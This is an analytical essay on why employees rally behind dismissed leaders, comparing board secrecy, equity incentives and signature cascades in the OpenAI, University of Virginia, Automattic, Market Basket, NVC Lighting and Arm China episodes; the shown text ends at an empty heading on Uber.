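The other reason is that directors fear resistance. This fear mostly affects what the board does before the vote. Directors who expect resistance, as Sutskever did at OpenAI, cannot consult many employees or give the leader much time to prepare an answer.

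Disclosure rules do little to change these incentives. A listed American company must announce a chief executive's departure within four business days, but it doesn't have to say why the person left. Private companies often don't have to announce anything.

A board that plans a leader's dismissal in secret to get it through the vote is in a poor position the next day. The managers who might have defended the decision were not told of it, the chosen successor is unprepared, and the leader can truthfully complain of having had no hearing. If the directors stay silent about their reasons, staff are left to judge them by how they carried out the dismissal, the part that looks worst. If they explain only several days later, after protests have begun, staff may suspect that they invented the reasons under pressure.

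Research on procedural fairness suggests a partial solution. Directors who can't disclose the evidence to staff can still let the leader respond to it, or hire an outside investigator, and tell staff that they have done so. But a real hearing requires notice, which gives the leader time to start phoning employees. The risk to the board is greatest where staff are most loyal, which is also where a secret procedure will cause the most anger.

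### The University of Virginia in June 2012

OpenAI's employees had many reasons to back Altman besides the board's silence, including his standing as a co-founder and the money at stake. The University of Virginia is a useful comparison because its president, Teresa Sullivan, was not a founder. She was a sociologist who had come from the University of Michigan less than two years earlier, and Virginia's professors held no shares whose value depended on her.

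Helen Dragas, who led the university's governing board, gathered support for Sullivan's removal by speaking to members individually, and the full board never met to debate it. On June 8, 2012, Dragas and her deputy, Mark Kington, told Sullivan that they had the votes, and she agreed to resign. The university announced her resignation two days later, citing a "philosophical difference of opinion". Dragas spoke of a fast-changing environment and the need for bolder leadership, but described no failure by Sullivan.

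The Faculty Senate declared no confidence in the board. Sullivan said little in public until June 18, when she defended her record to the board while a large crowd gathered outside. The board named an interim president early the next morning, and Kington resigned later that day. On June 21 Dragas published a list of ten challenges facing the university, including falling state funding and online teaching, but the protests continued. The governor, who appointed the board's members, told them to settle the matter by June 26 or he would ask them all to resign. They voted unanimously that day to reinstate Sullivan.

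Staff can evidently rally to a leader who lacks a founder's mystique, and can do so before hearing from that leader. The Virginia faculty had a week to get angry before Sullivan gave her side in any detail. But the university differed in other ways too. Professors expect a share in governing their university, so a secret decision offended them more than it might offend software engineers. Tenure made it safe for many of them to protest. Students, alumni and donors also objected, and the governor's ultimatum threatened the directors' seats, which faculty votes could not do.

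Dragas's explanation may have failed because it came eleven days after the announcement, or because it was unconvincing. Most of the ten challenges faced every public university, and it was not obvious why they required a new president that month.

### Automattic in September 2026

Automattic is the private company behind WordPress.com and the social network Tumblr. Its founder, Matt Mullenweg, was chief executive until September 9, 2026, when the board voted to put him on paid leave. Staff learned this from Mullenweg, who wrote in a message to the whole company that the finance chief, Mark Davies, had "conspired" with three directors "behind my back" (Cole, 2026, *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg Put on 'Leave of Absence'*). He said he had received the resolution 50 minutes before the meeting, and that the directors had refused him even a few hours for a lawyer to review it.

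Mullenweg's complaints were all about procedure. Toni Schneider, one of the three directors, wrote to staff afterwards that the board had asked him to step away and that Davies would be interim chief executive. Schneider expected "many questions" and said Davies and the leadership team would answer them, but gave no reason for the decision.

The opening closely matched the pattern, with a secret plan, an unexplained vote and a founder who told his side first. Mullenweg was back by late Thursday evening. In messages quoted in Slashdot's *Automattic's Matt Mullenweg Claims He's Back 'In Control'* (2026), he told staff that the board was "back in agreement" and that he hoped much of the episode had been a misunderstanding. The company said he was away for 33 hours and 20 minutes.

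No report describes a staff petition, a stoppage or a threat to resign during those hours. The best evidence that staff played a role is a company statement from the Saturday, which said that many executives and employees had posted support online (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days*). But the company issued that statement after Mullenweg had returned and regained control, and it apparently referred to messages he had been reposting himself.

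Mullenweg's votes are a much better explanation. In 2024 he said he controlled 84% of the voting power (Dina, 2026, *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg*). Part of that came from proxies, which are permissions to vote other people's shares. Techstrong.it reported that he wrote in 2021 that every funding round since 2011 had included proxies over the investors' shares, and that the company hasn't disclosed whether they are still in force. Under Delaware law, holders of a majority of votes can normally replace directors by signing a written consent, without calling a meeting, so someone with 84% could do it within hours.

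The directors' departures fit this explanation. Schneider and Sue Decker resigned from the board, and Mullenweg removed the third director, Ann Dunwoody, which a chief executive cannot do without shareholders' votes. Davies and the chief legal officer also lost their jobs. But nobody involved has confirmed how Mullenweg did it. In *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (Roytburg, 2026), a person familiar with BlackRock's investment in Automattic said the reversal "makes no sense to us".

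The directors have never explained their vote either. Roytburg describes a long internal dispute over Mullenweg's legal fight with WP Engine, a rival hosting company that had asked a court to penalise Automattic over missing messages. The dispute is a plausible motive, and pending litigation would also give the directors a strong reason to keep quiet, but the link to the vote is circumstantial.

Automattic can't show whether a board's silence would have produced a staff revolt, because the founder didn't need one to return and the episode was over in a day and a half. The workforce was also unusual, since 159 people who disagreed with Mullenweg had taken a buyout in 2024. Even so, some of those who remained said a week later that their questions had gone unanswered and that the company had closed an internal anonymous forum, according to *One Week After Board Crisis* (2026), a summary by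 the site WPNEWS. One described anger and a feeling of disrespect. Few people spoke, but their complaint was now about the reinstated founder's silence, which suggests that a leader can lose goodwill by staying silent, just as a board can.

### How much silence explains

Companies often part with chief executives after only a vague statement about new leadership, and the staff keep working, so the lack of an explanation is evidently not enough on its own to cause a revolt. It probably matters most when employees already admire the leader or fear for what they are building, because they then have a reason to assume an explanation that favours the leader.

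Staff can rally to a dismissed leader even when the reasons for the dismissal are known. At Uber in June 2017, investors forced out the founder, Travis Kalanick, after a series of public scandals, and more than 1,000 employees petitioned for his return. A fuller explanation from OpenAI's directors might have reduced the number of employees who signed the letter, particularly among those who only wanted to know what Altman had done. It would have had less effect on those who thought the company could not survive without him, or who expected to lose money if he left.

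## Why individual employees sign: money, peer pressure and numbers

### The share sale

OpenAI's employees had a direct financial interest in the outcome of the dispute over Altman. Much of their pay came as a stake in the company's future profits. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so they could turn that stake into cash only when the company arranged a sale.

In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI was discussing a tender offer, in which investors would buy shares from existing holders at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares* (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, 2023). The buyers, led by Thrive Capital, planned to spend up to $1 billion, possibly more. One billion dollars would buy about 1.2% of the company and, split equally among 770 employees, would come to $1.3 million each. In practice the split would have been uneven, and other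 investors could sell too.

The board dismissed Altman when the sale was in its final stages. By the next day, three former employees who had planned to sell expected a lower price or no sale at all, according to The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. The outlook improved that night, as staff worked to bring Altman back. On Monday, Fortune (2023) reported that the investors had not yet wired the money and called the deal "as good as dead" without him. The sale was back on track once he returned, The Information reported, and it closed in February 2024 at the original valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). An employee deciding on Monday whether to sign could therefore expect a large payment within weeks if Altman came back, and perhaps nothing if he didn't.

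The sale covered only a small part of what staff owned. According to Business Insider reporting relayed by Sohail in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, a typical OpenAI employee had a salary of at least $300,000 and equity worth $2 million over four years. If the company collapsed, the equity would be worth little or nothing.

Testimony at the 2026 trial suggests that the stakes were very unequal. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, confirmed that his was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). Sutskever put his at about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), and Brockman put his at almost $30 billion (Bloomberg, 2026, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*). By then OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, about ten times its 2023 valuation. Dividing by ten suggests that the three men had roughly $1 million,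 $700 million and $3 billion at stake in 2023, though these estimates are very rough because OpenAI issued more equity in between.

Musk's lawyers argued that money had led Brockman to support Altman. Brockman also had stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). But Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal, before Microsoft had made any offers. He may have expected to do well wherever Altman went next, but he risked a fortune by resigning that Friday.

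### Why the threat to leave was cheap

Signing the letter cost employees much less than leaving would have. At Davos in January 2024, Altman said that if staff had carried out their threat, it "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many was most of their wealth. He took the letter as a sign of how committed people were to the mission (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*). Self-interest could also explain the signatures. Someone whose wealth is tied up in OpenAI has good reason to threaten to leave if the threat is likely to rescue the company and they don't expect to have to go.

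A former employee later called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), another summary of Business Insider's reporting. A current employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Employees regarded Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and insiders said that those ready to leave would have preferred other AI startups, though the directors would have lost them either way.

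Microsoft's offer reduced what employees could lose by carrying out their threat to leave. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost $25 billion, which is about $32 million per employee, although the founders' stakes must account for much of that average. But more than 700 people had already signed by the time Microsoft's Kevin Scott publicly promised to match pay, which he did on Tuesday, according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*. The letter mentioned only an assurance of jobs. Sohail describes the agreement on pay as verbal, and one employee doubted that Microsoft would replace the equity they'd lose. So unless staff had heard more in private, most of them signed knowing that they would have jobs, but not whether they would be as well off.

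Money better explains why employees wanted the campaign to succeed than why each of them signed. Everyone with equity would gain from Altman's return, whether or not they signed. Suppose an employee has $2 million in equity that will be worthless unless Altman returns, and she thinks her signature raises the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point. Her signature is then worth $2,000 to her, which is enough to justify a minute's effort if signing is safe. But when 600 colleagues have already signed, one more name hardly changes the odds, so the last 150 or so signatories probably had other reasons.

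### Workers and managers as natural allies

Staff may defend a manager they don't particularly admire. In *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (2005), Pagano and Volpin built a mathematical model of how this happens when an outsider tries to take over a company.

In the model, a founder first sells most of the company's shares to many small investors and appoints a manager with a small stake. The manager decides what to pay the workers and how many get long-term contracts. An outside investor, called a raider, may then try to buy control. Whoever ends up in charge can renegotiate the remaining contracts and decides how closely to supervise. The workers then choose how hard to work, and the company pays out wages and profits.

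Workers in the model make an effort only if they have enough to lose by being caught slacking. The lowest wage that gives them enough to lose is *w* + *c*/*q*, where *w* is what they could earn elsewhere, *c* is the burden of that effort, measured in money, and *q* is the chance that a slacker gets caught. Closer supervision raises *q*, so the company can pay less.

Suppose, with invented figures, that effort costs each of 1,000 workers the equivalent of $10,000. If supervisors catch a quarter of slackers, the company must pay each worker $40,000 more than they could earn elsewhere to deter slacking. If supervisors catch half, $20,000 is enough, and the company saves $20 million. A manager with 2% of the shares would get only $400,000 of that saving. If avoiding strict supervision is worth $1 million to him, he will supervise lightly and pay generously, and the other shareholders will bear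 nearly all the cost. A raider who owned most of the shares would supervise strictly and pay less. The workers therefore prefer the manager, and they can trust him to keep paying well after the takeover threat has passed because doing so is in his own interest.

This gives both the manager and the workers reasons to resist the raider. The manager can sign long-term contracts that a raider could not renegotiate, which makes the company less attractive to buy. Workers can protest, as they did in Germany in 1997, when the steelmaker Krupp-Hoesch dropped a hostile bid for its rival Thyssen after two weeks of opposition from unions, politicians and the press. Workers who own shares can also refuse to sell them.

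That refusal can usually stop a bidder if the staff plan holds 15% of the shares. Under a 1987 Delaware law, a bidder who buys more than 15% of a company generally has to wait three years to complete the takeover unless he gets 85% of the shares. In the invented company, the takeover would raise the value of the workers' 15% by $3 million but cut their pay by $20 million, so they would sell only for an extra $17 million. The bidder has to pay the other shareholders what their shares will be worth after the takeover, so he profits only on shares he already owned. If he started with 5%, that profit is $1 million, which is less than the extra $17 million the workers would need, so the bid isn't worth making.

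The conclusion assumes that the manager has a small stake, controls pay and values a quiet life, and that the raider has enough at stake to be stricter. Pagano and Volpin also rule out bankruptcy, and they note that workers at a failing company may prefer a raider who offers more secure jobs.

OpenAI fits the model only loosely, because its directors were not trying to buy the company or cut anyone's pay. In the model, workers who own shares gain something if the raider succeeds, and they support the manager only because they would lose more in wages. OpenAI's staff did not face this conflict, because both their jobs and their equity looked safer with Altman. That helps explain why so few refused to sign. A workforce campaign is therefore not in itself good evidence of a leader's charisma, because well-paid staff might do the same for a manager without it.

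### Tests of whether employee shareholders protect managers

Several studies that Pagano and Volpin summarise support their prediction. Chaplinsky and Niehaus (1994) and Beatty (1995) found that companies with employee share plans tended to face fewer takeover attempts. That could partly reflect other differences between companies with and without such plans. Rauh (2003) tried to correct for this and estimated that each additional 1% of a company owned by employees lowered the chance of a takeover by up to two percentage points. When Delaware's courts approved another takeover defence in the mid-1990s, employee ownership there fell, which suggests that managers had been using staff shares partly to protect against takeovers.

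In the 1980s many American states made hostile takeovers harder. Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 1999 that annual wages at the protected companies rose by 1% to 2% more than in a comparison group. In a later study of individual plants, they found that wages rose by about 4% for white-collar workers but only 0.5% for blue-collar workers. Managers who felt safer from takeovers seem to have spent some of the shareholders' money on keeping staff happy, especially office staff.

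A later study by Ronald Masulis and his co-authors looked at companies where employees hold substantial voting rights. They found that these votes entrench managers and allow them to make acquisitions that reduce the company's value, but that employees support managers only if the managers treat them well. If that holds more widely, employee shareholders may restrain a leader who mistreats staff but do much less to restrain one who treats staff well at the expense of investors or the public.

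These studies are about votes and takeovers, not threats to resign, so they are more useful for explaining why employees might want to protect a manager than for predicting whether a campaign to do so would succeed.

### How each signature affects the next

An employee considering signing a letter against the board also wants to know how many others have signed. The board could easily dismiss five signatories but could hardly dismiss 500. As more colleagues threaten to leave, the company's equity also looks less valuable, which makes staying a worse choice.

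The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard account of such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He assigns each person a threshold, the share of others who must already have joined an action before that person joins. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. In a strike, for example, he would expect untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured teachers because they are easier to dismiss.

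His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of rioters they must see before joining, and the thresholds run from zero to 99. The person with a threshold of zero breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of one, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of two takes the place of the person with a threshold of one, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. The two crowds differ by only one person, yet a newspaper would probably describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

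The same thing could happen with a staff letter. The thresholds in this table are invented, for a company of 770 people.

| Number of employees | Share of staff who must have signed first | Total signatures once this group signs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 50 |
| 150 | 5% | 200 |
| 250 | 25% | 450 |
| 200 | 50% | 650 |
| 97 | 80% | 747 |
| 23 | Will never sign | 747 |

The first 50 signatures are more than 5% of the staff, so the 150 people who were waiting for 5% sign next. That makes 200 signatures, or 26%, which is just enough for the 250 people who were waiting for 25%. The letter ends up with signatures from 97% of the staff. But suppose ten of the 150 are slightly more cautious and wait for 30%. The count then stops at 190, just short of 25%, and three-quarters of the staff never sign. The directors would conclude that most of the staff accepted their decision, even though only ten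 people were more cautious than in the first case.

Friendships complicate this, because people pay more attention to colleagues they know. Granovetter imagines someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 out of 100 have joined. If 15 of their 20 friends have joined, and each friend counts double, it seems as if 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, have joined, so the person joins too. At a company, somebody whose whole team has signed may feel nearly alone in holding out even when most of the staff haven't signed. Prominent names, such as Murati's on OpenAI's letter, probably have a similar effect.

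Real campaigns may be less fragile than these examples suggest. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. In the company where signatures stopped at 190, three people signing on impulse would restart the process. Macy and Evtushenko also studied how collective action can succeed when the group has little interest in the outcome, which is more worrying for a board.

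### OpenAI's signature count

The number of signatures at OpenAI rose from around 500 early on Monday to more than 700 by about 11:30 a.m. in California, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Zahn's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (2023) reported nearly 600 in between. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Matches Pay For All OpenAI Workers* reported that an OpenAI engineer later put the count at 743. The final number was 747.

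This pattern is consistent with a cascade but isn't strong evidence of one. Employees who decided independently would also have signed at different times, as they woke up and read their messages. The count had to slow after 700 because only about 70 people were left. The first hundred or so signatures would have been the most informative, but by the time reporters had a number, about two-thirds of the staff had signed. To measure the effect of other people's signatures, a researcher would need to know when each person signed and how many names they could see.

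The letter may not have depended on each signature prompting the next. Many employees had threatened to resign over the weekend, before there was a letter to sign. In Granovetter's terms, OpenAI probably had many people with low thresholds, so the campaign would have grown even if a few of them had hesitated. Peer pressure is more likely to have mattered among the last few hundred signers.

### Signing without agreeing

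Some of those who signed may not have agreed with the letter. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view in public that one does not hold in private, because of social pressure. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he argues that people who take a public position weigh the outcome they want, how others will treat them, and the satisfaction of being honest. In a large group, one person can seldom change the outcome, so the choice depends on whether honesty is worth the damage to their reputation.

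By Monday afternoon, signing was the safer choice even for an OpenAI employee who had doubts about Altman. If Altman returned, he would be running the company again, and anyone with the list could work out which few colleagues had not signed. If he did not, the new management could hardly punish more than 700 people for signing.

Preference falsification also reinforces itself. A doubter who signs adds to the pressure on the next one, and colleagues who see the signature will probably assume it is sincere. Each doubter may then believe they are the only one.

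Some OpenAI employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, according to Sohail. This is weak evidence about how common the feeling was, because the employees were unnamed, their number is unclear, and they spoke after the campaign had succeeded, when some may have wanted to seem less devoted to Altman than the letter implied. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said at Davos that employees had believed bringing him back was the "right thing". Her account isn't neutral either, since Altman was running the company again when she spoke.

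A nearly unanimous public letter doesn't show how many employees privately agree with it, because very different levels of private support can produce the same count. If 740 of the 770 employees (96%) wanted Altman back and seven others signed to fit in, the letter would have 747 names. It would have the same number if only 400 (52%) wanted him back and 347 others signed to fit in. As the count approaches 100%, the people who haven't signed become more exposed, so the last signatures are the least reliable evidence of what employees think. Unverified signatures, like those at Nvidia in November 2026, are even weaker evidence.

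Sincere signatures are also hard to interpret when a letter combines several demands. The OpenAI staff letter called for both new directors and Altman's immediate return, so employees who mainly wanted an explanation, or wanted an inquiry first, had to endorse the whole letter or not sign.

Most signatories probably wanted Altman back, since many had spoken up before the letter and they stood to lose a lot without him. But the 97% who signed were willing to be seen supporting the campaign, and the share who actually supported it may have been lower.

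### What a secret ballot would add

A secret ballot would remove most of the reason to pretend. An outside firm could send each employee a single-use link and publish only the totals. In the US labour case *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the Supreme Court regarded a secret election as a better way to find out what workers want than signed union cards, but accepted the cards as evidence when an employer had made a fair election impossible.

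A secret ballot could also separate the questions that OpenAI's letter combined. It could ask whether the directors should resign and, separately, whether Altman should return at once, return only if an inquiry cleared him, or not return. If 97% of employees signed in public but only 60% voted in private for his immediate return, the difference would be a rough measure of social pressure.

A secret vote would not make employees better informed or less interested in their equity. An employee who had heard none of the evidence against Altman and expected to lose $2 million without him could sincerely vote for his return. A secret vote also would not be a very good guide to how many people would resign, because nobody has to stand by an anonymous answer. People who have signed a threat to resign will at least be embarrassed if they don't carry it out.

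Still, the answers would have been useful to OpenAI's directors on Monday night. If 40% had said privately that they would stay, the directors would have had some reason to think that about 300 people might still come to work.

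## Staff campaigns at Market Basket, NVC Lighting, Arm China and Uber

A small part of a company's staff can bring it to a halt by refusing to work. In July 2014, fewer than 600 of the 25,000 people at Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, started a stoppage that brought it close to bankruptcy, and their dismissed chief executive returned within six weeks. Workers at NVC Lighting, a Chinese manufacturer, struck for their founder in 2012, and he also came back. At Uber in 2017, more than 1,000 employees petitioned for Travis Kalanick's return, but he was not reinstated. Allen Wu, the head of Arm China, stayed in charge for almost two years after his board voted him out. Staff wrote letters supporting him, but he also held the company's official seal.

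### Market Basket in 2014

Arthur T. Demoulas was the founders' grandson, but Market Basket's staff were as attached to him as other workforces are to a founder. He had worked at the company for over 40 years and run it since 2008, and its store directors had been there for 34 years on average. *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015), a case study for MIT's business school, describes him phoning an employee to apologise for missing her mother's funeral. He was also financially generous to staff. The company contributed 15% to 20% of eligible employees' wages to a profit-sharing fund. When the fund lost money in the 2008 crash, the board, which Demoulas then controlled, used company cash to make up the loss.

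Arthur T. Demoulas's cousin, Arthur S. Demoulas, led the branch of the family that owned 50.5% of the shares. Some shareholders thought that Arthur T. spent their money too freely. In 2009, when directors questioned a planned staff bonus of $20 million to $40 million, he told them it was not his style "to request and ask for permission". This resembles the alliance in Pagano and Volpin's model, in which a manager treats workers well and the other shareholders bear most of the cost. But the shareholders were still doing well, since Market Basket's operating margin was 7.2% in 2012, against 4.1% at its rival Stop & Shop.

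The cousin's branch eventually gained control of the board when a relative switched sides, and the board fired Demoulas on June 23, 2014. It said he had failed to give directors information or meet them when asked. It replaced him with two outsiders who had held senior posts at the grocer Albertsons and the electronics chain RadioShack.

On July 18 most of the 200 people at headquarters, 300 warehouse workers and 65 truck drivers walked out. Deliveries stopped, and the shelves emptied of fresh food. Store employees mostly kept working but picketed in their free time and asked customers to shop elsewhere. Many did, and taped receipts from other supermarkets to Market Basket's windows. Some suppliers refused to deliver. Within two weeks sales had fallen by more than 90%, or about $11 million a day for a company with annual revenue of $4.6 billion. Ton and colleagues write that every store stayed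 open, although a director later testified that all of them eventually closed.

Supervisors and managers joined ordinary workers in the protest, according to OnLabor's *A Backgrounder*. They risked their jobs because American labour law lets a company fire supervisors who walk off the job, as WBUR's *Market Basket Shows Power Of Organized Labor Without Unions* (2014) explains. The board fired eight managers it believed were leading the protest. The campaign also hurt people who had not chosen it. The company let go all its part-time staff, who made up about 70% of store employees, and local farmers had to sell their crops elsewhere at lower prices. Some employees who did not join reported harassment.

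Demoulas returned through a buyout, whereas OpenAI's directors simply reversed their decision. On August 27 his side of the family agreed to buy the cousins' 50.5% for $1.6 billion, and he went back to work immediately. The walkout was reducing the value of the cousins' shares every day, but the sale was possible only because the cousins already wanted to sell and Demoulas's side could borrow the money. The cousins had been trying to sell much of their stake since 2010. Market Basket had no debt and owned a great deal of property, so lenders were willing to provide $1 billion against its real estate and another $600 million.

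Demoulas says he had nothing to do with the walkout, but Vice Chancellor Laster (2026) did not believe him in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a Delaware ruling on his later dismissal. Demoulas's top lieutenant testified that Demoulas had asked more than once whether they could get store managers to lock the doors if the cousins fired him. If Laster is right, the campaign was partly Demoulas's own work, though the employees' loyalty may still have been sincere, and many gave up six weeks' pay for it.

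Market Basket did well after 2014, and by 2025 it had 90 stores and revenue of almost $8 billion. Demoulas also became harder to oversee. At trial, he could not think of a time when the directors who served with him after his return had voted against something he wanted.

### Market Basket in 2025

The second challenge to Demoulas came from the three sisters who had helped him buy out the cousins. Each owned about 20% of the company, and he owned about 28%. From 2019 they used their combined majority to elect three outside directors, who wanted to receive budgets, approve large building projects, and hear from other managers. They also objected to his plan for his son or daughter to succeed him. In August 2024 they gave him a written list of requests, including one that the company not celebrate the tenth anniversary of the walkout, but a publicity campaign celebrating it began five days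 later.

In April 2025 two people, one of them the son of one of Demoulas's sisters and a company employee, told the directors that Demoulas's lieutenants were warning staff to be ready to choose sides. The directors did not check either report. They then learned that Demoulas had paid staff a $15 million bonus in recognition of the 2014 campaign without telling the board. On May 28 they suspended him with pay, along with his main lieutenants, two of his children and his brother-in-law. They dismissed him on September 9, after an investigation and a failed mediation.

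The investigators concluded that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for a walkout if the board fired him. They worked for Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that also represented the directors, so their report was not independent. Demoulas's spokesperson called the process a "farcical cover up for a coup", according to GBH's *Firing of Market Basket CEO worries loyal customers* (2025), but Laster notes that Demoulas and his lawyers never disputed the report's conclusions.

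The directors asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to confirm that Demoulas's dismissal was valid. By the trial, nobody disputed their legal power to dismiss him, so the court had to decide whether they had acted in good faith. On April 20, 2026, Laster ruled that they had. He accepted that Demoulas was a good operator, but held that directors can also consider a chief executive's resistance to oversight.

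Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains what the ruling lets a board do when it expects a fight. Directors don't have to investigate every rumour exhaustively. They can form a committee that leaves out a colleague who might warn the chief executive, and they don't have to give the chief executive enough notice to organise a defence, though they cannot actively deceive anyone. The ruling therefore protects much of the secrecy that angered staff at OpenAI. Demoulas announced in June 2026 that he would not appeal, Boston 25 News reported, though his spokesperson still called his removal a coup.

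Employees did not walk out a second time. The Salem News (2025) found 22 busy checkout lines at one store that December, and Laster wrote that the company had performed well since Demoulas left.

One likely reason is that the directors removed the potential organisers first. In 2014 the board dismissed Demoulas and two senior executives but left most of the other experienced managers in their jobs, with more than three weeks to plan a response. In 2025 the board cut off the lieutenants' access to the company on the same day as Demoulas's. Two of the lieutenants still visited more than 25 company sites to rally support, until the company obtained an injunction.

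Staff also had less reason to fear the new management. The directors promised to keep the bonuses, profit-sharing and low prices. Chesto (2025), in *What's happening inside Market Basket?*, reported two weeks after the suspension that the regular June bonuses had arrived on time and that reporting lines in the stores had not changed. Experienced insiders ran the business, and the finance chief later became interim chief executive. The directors had also told the press on the first day that they acted because of the suspected walkout and their disputes with Demoulas, so staff had an explanation, even if they didn't believe it.

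The family dispute had become harder to take sides in. A shopper told the Concord Monitor (2025) that he had understood the 2014 dispute as a struggle between "good Arthur" and "bad Arthur", but did not know whether the sisters were good or bad people. Others thought they could no longer afford a protest. Justin Prince, who lost his part-time job at Market Basket during the 2014 boycott and now worked there again, asked how people who were struggling to pay for basics could go on strike. Thomas Kochan, who co-wrote the MIT case study, told GBH that it was very hard for such a campaign to succeed, and that the 2014 one had needed the support of the press, the community and politicians.

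Some employees may have been quiet out of fear. Two supporters of Demoulas at headquarters spoke to Chesto only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. In September the board dismissed Sue Dufresne, an employee of 30 years, citing her unauthorised statements to newspapers, according to Tewksbury Carnation's *Market Basket Board Fires Sue Dufresne* (2025). Her dismissal came too late to explain why nobody walked out that summer, but it would have discouraged anyone considering a walkout later.

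A walkout would also have had no obvious way to succeed. The sisters were not looking to sell their 61% stake, which would be worth almost $3 billion based on one director's valuation of the company at $4.8 billion or more. These differences all came at once, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Demoulas's side maintains that nobody was seriously planning a walkout, and it may be right.

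### NVC Lighting in 2012

Wu Changjiang co-founded NVC Lighting in 1998 and built it into one of China's largest lighting companies. In 2005 his two co-founders agreed to buy him out, but the company's distributors insisted that he stay, and within days the co-founders sold to him instead.

On May 25, 2012, Wu resigned as chairman and chief executive, citing his health, as Yang and Huo (2012) reported in *China Trade News*. Andrew Yan, whose investment firm SAIF Partners was a major shareholder, became chairman. Schneider Electric, a French company that also owned shares, took charge of management. Wu soon made it known that he wanted to return. Yan said Wu must first explain an official inquiry involving him, clear up undisclosed deals between NVC and businesses connected to him, and agree to obey the board.

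Workers struck from July 13 to 25 and declared on banners that they would not resume work until Wu came back. One employee called him the staff's "spiritual leader", and some wanted Schneider thrown out. Managers resigned, suppliers stopped deliveries, and the distribution network threatened to break up. Yang and Huo wrote in late August that the investors still refused to reinstate him, despite the great harm to the company. By then Wu was asking suppliers to resume deliveries, presumably because he did not want to come back to a ruined business.

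The investors gave way gradually. In September the board appointed Wu to head a temporary committee to run operations, and in January 2013 it made him chief executive again. The strike had ended weeks before the first concession, so the suppliers and distributors probably did more than the workers to keep up the pressure.

Wu then lost his position to Wang Donglei, whom he had brought in as an ally. Wang's company bought most of Wu's shares at the end of 2012, and Wang became chairman and fell out with him. Shareholders voted Wu off the board in August 2014 (Toh, *NVC Lighting founder probed by mainland authorities*). That October, police in Huizhou, the southern city where NVC began, opened an investigation into the misuse of company funds (LEDinside, *Former NVC Lighting Chairman Wu Changjiang Arrested for Misappropriating Funds*). They detained Wu in December.

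The main allegation was that Wu had secretly pledged a subsidiary's bank deposits as security for other companies' loans. As a result, banks took RMB 549 million (about $90 million) from the subsidiary, according to LEDinside's *Police File for Former NVC Lighting Chairman’s Detainment*. In December 2016 a court in Huizhou convicted him of misappropriating company funds and embezzlement and sentenced him at first instance to 14 years in prison.

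Wu made these pledges after his return, so the strikers could not have known about them, and his conviction does not prove that the investors' suspicions in 2012 were correct. But Yan had asked about Wu's private business connections and had wanted him to accept the board's authority. The pressure to reinstate Wu made it much harder to insist on answers or on that authority.

### Arm China from 2020 to 2022

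Arm, the British chip designer, sold 51% of its Chinese business to a group of investors in 2018, and Allen Wu became head of the joint venture. Like Demoulas, he was not a founder. In June 2020 the board voted seven to one to remove him. Arm and Hopu, the investment firm leading the Chinese shareholders, said complaints from a whistleblower and from current and former employees had led to an investigation. They said it found undisclosed conflicts of interest. Wu had set up an investment fund that did business with Arm China's customers. He denied wrongdoing and disputed the vote.

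Some staff had helped make the case against Wu, but others appeared to defend him. That July, Arm China's official social media account published an open letter in the name of its employees, asking the Chinese government to protect the company. It is hard to know how many employees agreed with it. Wu still ran the company and controlled their jobs, so refusing to support him was riskier than it would have been if his dismissal had taken effect.

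Wu's main protection was his control of the company's seal and his registration as its legal representative. A Chinese company stamps its seal on contracts and official filings much as a Western executive signs them. The legal representative is the person the authorities recognise as able to act for the company. To register a successor, the board ordinarily needed documents stamped with the seal, which Wu would not hand over. The directors had passed a resolution removing him but had little other power to stop him from dealing with banks, customers and staff as the company's head.

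Wu would still have had the seal and the registration without the staff letter. If he had lost them in June 2020, the letter alone would not have enabled him to sign a contract or operate a bank account. The letter may have helped him politically by presenting a boardroom dispute as a threat to an important Chinese technology company, but there is no good evidence that it influenced officials.

Wu's control ended in April 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative and two new chief executives took over. Officials and shareholders brought about the change, which did not depend on the staff turning against him. By then Arm had lacked effective control over its largest route into China for almost two years, which complicated efforts by its owner, SoftBank, to sell it or list its shares. Lawsuits over the dispute continued after Wu left.

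### Uber in 2017

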